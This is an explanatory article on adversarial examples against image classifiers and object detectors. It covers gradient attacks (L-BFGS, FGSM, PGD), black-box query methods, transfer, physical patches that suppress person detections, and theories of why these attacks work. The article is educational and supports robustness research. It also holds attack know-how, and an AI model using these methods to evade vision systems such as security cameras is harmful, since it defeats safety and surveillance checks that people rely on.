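# Adversarial Examples and Physical Objects That Fool Computer Vision

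## Image classifiers, object detectors and what an attacker changes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person still recognises it. In a well-known case, described in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier label it a rifle. They photographed it from different viewpoints, and the classifier labelled 82 of the 100 photos as a rifle, 16 as something else and 2 as a turtle.

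The term "adversarial examples" dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images they had changed too slightly for a person to notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such inputs under "evasion attacks", in which the attacker acts after training and leaves the model unchanged. NIST uses a separate category, poisoning, for tampering with the training data or the model itself.

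### Images, classifiers and loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, so a colour image 300 pixels wide and 300 high is a list of 270,000 numbers. Each number commonly takes up 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness, and researchers usually rescale these levels to run from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on).

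A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. The turtle's classifier was trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels. It is a neural network, which passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score for every label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the answer. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a classifier of this kind cannot return "none of these" unless that is one of its labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write only that one treats the outputs as probabilities, and softmax does not ensure that answers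 given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

The loss measures how wrong the output is for a given image and its correct label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Unlike the predicted label, which jumps from one value to another, the loss changes gradually with the numbers used to compute it, so one can calculate which small changes to those numbers raise or lower it.

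### One gradient for the weights, another for the pixels

The gradient is the list of those slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together by working backwards through the layers. In training, the image and its label stay fixed while the computer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over many images. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, takes the slopes with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Mądry and Kolter present the two as one method, because gradient descent finds a bad perturbation (the difference between the altered input and the original) as readily as it finds good parameters for the model.

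Three pixels are enough to see this work. Take a grey image with the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and a classifier with two labels, turtle and rifle, whose weights are 2, −3 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (2 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.3) = 0.3

The probability of "turtle" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), or 57%, and the probability of "rifle" is the other 43%. The correct label is "turtle", so the loss is 0.55.

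In a training step, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the matching pixel times −0.43, where 0.43 is the probability of the wrong label. The three slopes are −0.26, −0.17 and −0.13. All are negative, so raising any weight lowers the loss. Subtracting the slopes changes the weights to 2.26, −2.83 and 1.13, which raises the probability of "turtle" for the same image to 64%.

The attacker changes the pixels, with the weights restored to their original values. The slope of the loss with respect to each pixel is −0.43 times the matching weight, or −0.85, 1.28 and −0.43. To raise the loss, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second.

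| Image | Pixels | Score | Turtle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% | turtle |
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% | turtle |
| Every pixel moved 0.1 against the classifier | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.3 | 43% | rifle |

Both altered images differ from the original by 0.1 in every pixel. In the brightened image, the effects of these changes on the score cancel exactly, while in the attacker's image they all move the score in the same direction.

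In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a two-class model of this kind to build intuition. They point out that this recipe is exact for such a model, meaning that no other change of up to 0.1 per pixel does more damage. In a deep network, the slopes shift as the image changes, so a single step is only an approximation. Attackers commonly take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

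### Measuring the change

Most studies of image files report the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 distance is the root of the summed squares, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. The attack on the three-pixel image has an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.17. (Some studies count the altered pixels instead, a measure called L0.)

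The best attack depends on how the change is measured. To minimize the largest change to any pixel, an attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, and anything over 0.05 per pixel is enough to flip the toy classifier. To minimize the L2 distance, the attacker changes the pixels with the heaviest weights most. Moving the three pixels by −0.043, +0.064 and −0.021 brings the score to zero at an L2 distance of 0.080, compared with 0.087 for equal changes.

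On a full-sized picture, the two measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. Turning a single black pixel white in the 300-by-300 colour image gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, and an L2 distance of 1.7. Shifting every number by one 8-bit level, a change no one could see, gives an L∞ distance of only 0.004 but an L2 distance of 2.0. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure captures how similar two pictures look to a person, but they use these distances anyway, mostly because earlier work had. In this literature, "small" therefore means small by the stated formula.

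Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Many later researchers instead fix a perturbation budget, the largest allowed distance from the original image, and make the wrong label as probable as they can within it. In both approaches, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The first approach measures the size of the perturbation, while the second measures the attack's success rate, which means little unless the budget is also reported.

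### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts. The turtle attack was targeted at a label the researchers had drawn at random, and it succeeded in 82% of the photos. If any wrong label had counted, the success rate would have been 98%. ImageNet has five turtle labels, and Athalye and colleagues treated all five as correct, so mistaking one species for another did not count as a success. Some target labels are also easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

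Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and can at most send it images and read its answers. NIST also recognises a range of "gray-box" attacks between the two, where the attacker might, for example, know the model's design but not its weights.

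NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and black-box attacks as the most practical, while Carlini and Wagner call full access a "conservative and realistic assumption". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker can make up for missing knowledge. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the slopes by trial. For example, if brightening the first toy pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of "turtle" from 57.4% to 57.9%, the attacker can calculate the slope for that pixel from the change. Doing this one value at a time for the colour picture would take some 270,000 queries, but NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Other methods use only the final label and search along the boundary where it changes. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that one with full knowledge, and rely on transfer, the tendency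 of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

Some attackers fool vision systems without using gradients. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Laboratory results obtained with gradients are therefore stronger evidence of a model's weaknesses than of what attackers do.

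### Object detectors

A classifier assigns one label to the whole picture. In cars and security cameras, engineers use an object detector to identify which objects are present and where they are. The detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

*You Only Look Once* (2015) introduced a widely used design. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box has a confidence, which reflects how likely it is to hold an object and how well it fits. The network also predicts class probabilities for each cell, which estimate how likely an object there is to be, for example, a person, a dog or a car. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's probability for a class gives the box's score for that class. A box with a confidence of 0.9 in a cell with a "person" probability of 0.8 has a person score of 0.72.

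Most of the proposed boxes are useless and have to be discarded. The microscope detector in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-Time Localization and Classification in Feedback Digital Microscopy* (2020), built on a later version of the same design, does this in the usual way. Its 13-by-13 grid proposes 5 boxes per cell, or 845 per image. It first drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.6. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so a second step, non-maximum suppression, keeps only the box with the highest confidence where boxes overlap by more than a set amount.

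A detector's confidence threshold lets an attacker hide a person without making the detector report them as something else, an option that a classifier does not offer. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the detector reports nothing there if its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.55. But the attacker has to lower the confidence of every box that could report the person, because when the best box falls below the threshold, a slightly larger or shifted neighbour may still clear it. NIST gives this need to succeed in many boxes at different scales as the reason detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. The success rate of an attack on a detector also depends on the threshold the operator chooses, so a pattern that hides someone at 0.6 can fail at 0.3.

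### Digital and physical attackers

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set each pixel. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish these digital attacks, which change the pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which happen earlier. Most physical attacks change the object, for instance with a sticker on a stop sign, but some interfere with the camera, for instance with a transparent film over the lens.

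The digital setting is realistic for a website that accepts uploaded pictures, since the attacker supplies the file. For a car, the attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the model, which *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) treats as difficult to obtain in the real world. If a pattern still works after it is printed and re-photographed, the attacker no longer needs that access, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out.

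In exchange, the attacker loses control of the exact pixel values the model receives. Athalye and colleagues describe this with a function t. The attacker chooses x, the colours on a surface, but the model receives t(x), where t represents everything that affects the image along the way, including the camera's angle and distance, the light, the background and sensor noise. The attacker does not choose t, and it differs in every photo. Printing adds further errors because printers do not reproduce colours exactly.

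Even a mild loss can undo an attack. Suppose that printing and blur leave only 40% of each change in the three-pixel example, so that the pixels move by 0.04 instead of 0.1. The score is then 0.06 and the answer is "turtle" again. A stronger pattern would survive but be easier to see, and Wei and colleagues observe that physical patterns are often made visible so that the camera can pick them up. Distances between image files are much less useful here. A physical attacker is more often limited by the area available for the pattern and by whether passers-by find it odd.

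Researchers still do most of the design work on a computer. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's architecture, weights and loss function. The attacker optimises a patch (a confined printed pattern) digitally, then places it on or around a vehicle that a camera photographs from the air. The paper justifies assuming this much knowledge by saying that it shows the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability. An attacker with this knowledge can do at least as much damage as one who knows less, but the measured damage is not a guaranteed upper bound, because a better-designed patch might do more. A patch may also fail only because its designers optimised it badly or modelled the camera poorly.

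## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples about two years before he published them. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he tells Alexandr Wang that he discovered them in 2011 but was at first too lazy to write them up. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University suggested a joint paper on several odd properties of neural networks. Some contributors decided their material was not interesting enough and dropped out, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples.

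In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) draw on a talk by Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, to explain how the work began. Szegedy's group wanted to see what a network had learned, not to study attackers. They looked for the smallest change that would make the network relabel an image, expecting it to alter the object or its background noticeably. Instead, the label changed while the picture looked the same. This account is second-hand, and Szegedy gave his own from memory. The 2011 date also can't apply to every result in Szegedy's paper, because AlexNet, the network behind its best-known pictures, dates from 2012.

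Szegedy and colleagues put the paper online on 21 December 2013. In 2024, ICLR, the machine-learning conference where they presented it, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

The paper's other finding was about single units, the individual numbers that a layer passes on to the next. To learn what a unit responds to, researchers would collect the images that gave it the highest values and look for a common theme, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions, each a random weighted mixture of all the units in a layer, and found themes that were just as easy to recognise. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's values taken together and that single units are not special. Their comparison also needs a control that uses randomly chosen images. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*,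 slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, the speaker pointed out that people find themes even in random lists of words, and wondered how much meaning they would read into a random handful of training images.

### Searching for the smallest change

The search starts with an image x and a label l that is wrong for it. The aim is to find the shortest perturbation r that makes the classifier f give that label:

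minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every number in x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation. Because a label has no slope to follow, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on it with a penalty:

minimise c × ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every number in x + r still between 0 and 1

They computed this loss for the attacker's label, so it is low when the network assigns that wrong label with high confidence. The first term grows with the size of the change, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the second.

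The effect of c is easy to see in the three-pixel turtle-or-rifle classifier, where the original image scores 0.3. With "rifle" as the target, the best r for several values of c is as follows:

| c | L2 distance moved | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | turtle |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.14 | turtle |
| 1.85 | 0.086 | −0.02 | rifle |
| 1 | 0.350 | −1.01 | rifle |

When c is 3, the penalty for any change exceeds the reduction in loss, so the best choice is to leave the image alone. When c is 1, the search goes well past the point where the label flips. The crossover is at a c of about 1.87, where the L2 distance is 0.080, the smallest that can flip this classifier's label.

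A line search finds the crossover by trying one value of c after another. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they wanted the smallest c that succeeds, but because c multiplies the distance, the smallest change comes with the largest c that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim more clearly as finding the c that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance. (They also square the distance, which changes the useful values of c but not the idea.)

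For each value of c, the box-constrained L-BFGS algorithm searches for the best r. Plain gradient descent uses only the slopes, so it has to take small steps. Newton's method also uses the curvature, meaning how quickly each slope changes as each number changes, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. But a colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 numbers, and a full table of curvatures would have more than 22 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building this table by estimating the curvature from its last few steps and how the slopes changed over them. ("L" stands for limited memory, and "BFGS" for the four mathematicians who developed the underlying method.) "Box-constrained" means that every number must stay between 0 and 1. If a number reaches one of these limits, the algorithm holds it there and continues with the others.

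This procedure gives the exact answer when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as it is for the three-pixel classifier. The loss of a deep network has many separate dips, and the search may end in one that is not the lowest. The distances that Szegedy and colleagues reported are therefore upper bounds, and a smaller perturbation may exist for any of their images.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, starting from photographs that it labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph they printed "ostrich". They say they chose these examples at random and did not pick among the results afterwards.

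The researchers measured distortion by dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of values in the image, which gives the typical change per value. The average over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. They magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

They also tested a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on top of it to label images "car" or "not car". Small changes to photographs of cars made the classifier label them "not car".

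Most of their measurements come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. A network with two hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of 200 units each misread 1.5% of ordinary test digits. Its accuracy on the adversarial versions was 0%, because the search counts only misread images as solutions. The main finding is that the changes were small, with an average distortion of 0.063.

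For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The random changes were about 16 times as large as the directed ones but did less harm, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the deeper network, so the effect did not depend on having many layers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people often interpreted the results as a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. Their own explanation started from this observation. Szegedy and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights. It was harder to fool,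 requiring a distortion of 0.14, but it misread 20% of unaltered test digits.

### The first transfer measurements between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were just quirks of a particular network, left over from the random weights it started training with. They did this by giving the images they had made for one network to others.

They first compared six MNIST classifiers that differed in design or in the penalty on their weights. The classifiers' error rates on images made for another classifier ranged from 2% to 87%, partly because some images were distorted more than others. Images made for the heavily penalised linear classifier, with a distortion of 0.14, fooled the others 34% to 76% of the time. Images made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, with a distortion of 0.058, fooled the others only 2% to 29% of the time. Some of these errors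 would have happened anyway, because the weakest classifiers also misclassified many unaltered digits.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same layout, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They then made adversarial versions of the test digits for each network and recorded the errors of all three. Finally, to control for perturbation size, they enlarged every perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

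| Images made for | Distortion | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

The perturbations made for A raised C's error rate to only 5.9% at their original size, but to 43% when enlarged. Random noise of either size caused errors in fewer than 3% of cases.

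The search method explains much of the difference. It stops as close as it can to the point where one network's answer changes, so another network can still classify the image correctly if its boundary lies slightly further out. Enlarging the perturbation moves the image past both boundaries, but only if the direction is harmful to both networks. It often was, even for networks trained on entirely different images, and more often for networks that shared training data (98% and 96% for A and B). The experiment used small networks and simple grey digits, and it gives no transfer rates for ImageNet photographs.

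### How much a network can magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change to the input could grow into a large change in the output. For each layer of AlexNet with weights, they calculated an upper bound on how many times longer a change can be when it leaves the layer than when it entered. Mathematicians call such a number a Lipschitz constant. The five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three fully connected layers after them have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all eight is about 790,000. (This leaves out the network's normalisation layers, which rescale values and have a bound of their own.)

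A small bound on how far a change to the input can move the score would guarantee safety against small changes. In the three-pixel classifier, a change of length d can move the score by at most 3.74 × d, where 3.74 is the length of the weight vector, √(2² + 3² + 1²). The score is 0.3, so no change shorter than 0.3 / 3.74, or 0.080, can flip the answer. This bound is exact and matches the smallest successful change in the table above.

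The product of the layers' bounds can be far too high for a deep network, because each layer reaches its bound only for changes in its own worst direction. For example, one layer might multiply a first number by 10 and a second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers leave both numbers unchanged.

For AlexNet, the resulting guarantee is almost useless. If the winning label's score leads the next by 10, a bound of 790,000 guarantees only that changes with an L2 distance below about 0.000009 can't alter the label. The changes that produced the ostrich labels had a distance of roughly 2.5 for an image 224 pixels square. The calculation doesn't show where between these two figures changes can start to alter the label. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples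 exist, and that their calculation does not explain transfer. The 2014 *Notes* add that a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, whereas an adversarial example concerns inputs close to one image.

### Are adversarial examples dense?

AlexNet and the digit classifiers did well on test images they had never seen, yet they misclassified altered versions that looked the same. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, so that a test set almost never contains one, but also "dense", like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test image.

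Rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, are "dense", meaning that there is one between any two numbers on a line, however close together. But a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. At the Carnegie Mellon reading group, Martin Azizyan pointed out that a classifier could similarly be wrong on a dense set without any effect on its average error. The speaker agreed, but wished good luck to anyone trying to prove that there is "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

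Taken literally, the conjecture is false for these networks. Their scores are continuous functions of the pixels, so a small enough change in the image changes the scores only slightly. If the correct label leads by a clear margin, the image has a neighbourhood in which that label always wins, whereas a dense set of adversarial examples would have members in every neighbourhood. The three-pixel classifier has a safe neighbourhood with a radius of 0.080. Even the loose bound for AlexNet gives a radius above zero if the normalisation layers also have a finite bound.

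The other half of the comparison fails for the same reason. If a wrong label scores clearly higher than the others on an altered image, every image close enough to it also gets that wrong label. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with some volume, unlike fractions, which fill none, so random sampling has a chance of hitting them, though possibly a tiny one.

A weaker version of the idea fits the experiments well. For every sample they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image a short distance away, while random noise at a similar distance rarely caused an error. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow likewise writes that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. At the reading group, David Choi, an audience member, suggested an explanation for the nearby misclassified images that does not require a dense set. In a space with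 very many dimensions, most of the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. If the images that share a label form such a body, most of them will be near a boundary with another label unless the gap between classes is very wide. His suggestion was not a proof, and it does not explain why the same perturbation so often fools two networks.

### Spam filters, malware and the question of priority

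By 2013, people had been deliberately fooling machine-learning systems for about a decade. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, studied how to get spam past a linear filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. A spammer who knows the weights can misspell the words that count most against the message and add words that count most in its favour. A few changes can be enough, and the message stays readable. The attack on the three-pixel classifier works the same way. Before 2010, researchers were already trying to protect filters by spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

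Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples, and in a nonlinear SVM that boundary can curve. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinear transformation was protecting the detector. Biggio and his colleagues at the University of Cagliari thought that the attack was the wrong one because it was suited to linear classifiers, and that the gradient would show which features to change in a nonlinear classifier as well.

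They published the result in September 2013, three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared online, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe a classifier by a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker wants the lowest possible score within a fixed distance of the original:

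minimise g(x) such that the distance from x to the original is at most d_max

The algorithm computes the gradient of g, takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers g, and repeats. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps bring no real improvement. Biggio and colleagues continued past the boundary between the classes because a defender could adjust the threshold slightly to defeat a sample that barely crossed the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations had a similar weakness when tested on a second network.

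Gradient descent can also reach regions with no training data, where the classifier's score means little. To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues added an optional "mimicry" term that favors samples that resemble known legitimate ones.

They illustrated the method by making an SVM classify an MNIST "3" as a "7". They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 levels per pixel, in steps of 10. Without the mimicry term, the SVM reliably misclassified the altered image, which only weakly resembled a 7. Adding the term made the image look like a mixture of the two digits. In their later history, Biggio and Roli describe these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear algorithms, which overstates the experiment because its SVM was linear.

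The nonlinear tests in the 2013 paper were on PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear SVM. Nonlinear SVMs resisted somewhat better but also failed. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, because their score was almost flat in places and the descent stalled there. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction in those places, and many more of the files then got through.

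Biggio and colleagues also measured transfer. They trained a substitute classifier, with the same type of learning algorithm as the target, on 100 files labeled by querying the target. An attack designed against the substitute worked on the target only slightly less often than one designed with full knowledge of the target. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer under harder conditions, between independently trained networks with different architectures.

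Who was first depends on the claim. Deliberate evasion of a learned classifier dates from 2004 at the latest. Of the two groups, Biggio and colleagues were the first to publish a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and the first to publish a measurement of transfer. Szegedy's recollection of 2011 would make his discovery earlier, but it was unpublished and could not inform anyone else's work. Biggio and Roli describe a "parallel discovery" from different starting points. They mainly criticize later researchers, who took 2014 as the start of the field and rediscovered much that was already known.

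Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, demonstrated them on a leading image classifier, and showed that the changes could be almost invisible. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, treat "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as equivalent terms, but they see the newer work as distinct because it requires a minimal perturbation. An early attack on a spam filter, by contrast, might change every character in a message.

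Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They are right about security testing, because an attacker who can make a larger change will do so and get a more reliable result. But the small changes showed that AlexNet did not classify images the way people do, even when its labels matched theirs on ordinary photographs. It gave a new label to a photograph in which a person could see no difference, whereas a spam filter that misses a heavily rewritten message may have been given a message that really was different.

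The two lines of research stayed separate for some time. In November 2014, the speaker at Carnegie Mellon suggested that someone should try the attack on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published such an attack fourteen months earlier.

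## Why small changes fool a network, and other networks too

The 2013 results showed that a tiny change in the right direction could change a network's answer even when much larger random noise did not, and that a change made for one network often fooled another. Researchers have since proposed different explanations, attributing these effects to the network's arithmetic, the data it learns from, or the way it stores what it has learned.

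### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear classifier like the three-pixel one, but with n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m and the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction pushes the score the wrong way, the score changes by ε × m × n. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

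A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.001 and that the attacker may change each input by 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The score then shifts by:

signs aligned with the weights: 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 = 4.72

signs chosen at random: √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 = 0.012 (typical size)

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel out, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs, the aligned change therefore has √150,528, or 388, times the effect of the random one. In a two-label classifier, a shift of 4.72 can cut the probability of the correct label from 91% to 9%, while a shift of 0.012 changes it by about a tenth of a percentage point. For a 784-pixel digit the ratio is 28, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random changes 16 times as large as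 the directed ones did less harm.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such networks are too linear to resist an attack designed for a linear model.

### One step or many

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the loss as linear near the image. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes of the loss with respect to each input, then for a small perturbation r:

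loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + rₙgₙ

The attacker can maximise each product separately. As no entry of r may exceed ε in size, each product is largest when the entry is ε with the same sign as its slope. The whole perturbation is therefore:

r = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the sizes of the slopes. The method needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed many. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

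| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so it is still close to linear. An RBF (radial basis function) network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to images near a stored pattern. It still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence.

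A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that nearly all of a digit's pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is on a different scale because they had rescaled those images. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network, on an ImageNet photograph with a budget of only 0.007, about one brightness step on that network's scale.

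Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times and recalculates the gradient each time:

next x = clip(current x + α × sign(gradient at current x))

Here α is the step size. The clip operation moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack had already combined gradient steps with moving the result back into the permitted region.

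PGD typically takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first three levels (each 1/255) and lowers it after that. The single-step method brightens the pixel by all eight levels, well past the peak at three. PGD moves it to two, then four, then back to two, and so stays close to the peak.

### What linearity leaves unexplained

When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along a single direction, the maxout network's scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε values. This is good evidence that the network behaves linearly along that direction.

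But a linear classifier with many inputs can still be robust. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with 3,072 inputs, in which a classifier has to tell all-white images (every value near 1) from all-black ones (every value near −1). A linear classifier that adds up the values withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value, because the image's own values add up to more than the attacker's changes. In the calculation above, a shift of 4.72 changes the classification only if the original score is smaller than that, and linearity does not explain why training so often leaves such a small margin.

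Nakkiran then trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images, with about a tenth of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. He kept training it until it had also memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Fitting noise can therefore create adversarial examples even when the task contains no fragile patterns.

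### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether a dog's ears or a faint arrangement of pixels that no person would notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work by altering patterns that people can't see but that help classify ordinary photographs.

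"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, adjusted so that it averages zero. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. If the average is 0.1 and the attacker can move the feature by 0.3 on any image, the average falls to −0.2. The feature is then useful but non-robust, because under attack it points to the wrong label on average.

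To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. They chose a new label for each training image, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and recorded the new label as if it were correct. The perturbations had an L2 size of 0.5, or roughly two brightness steps per value. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

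| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
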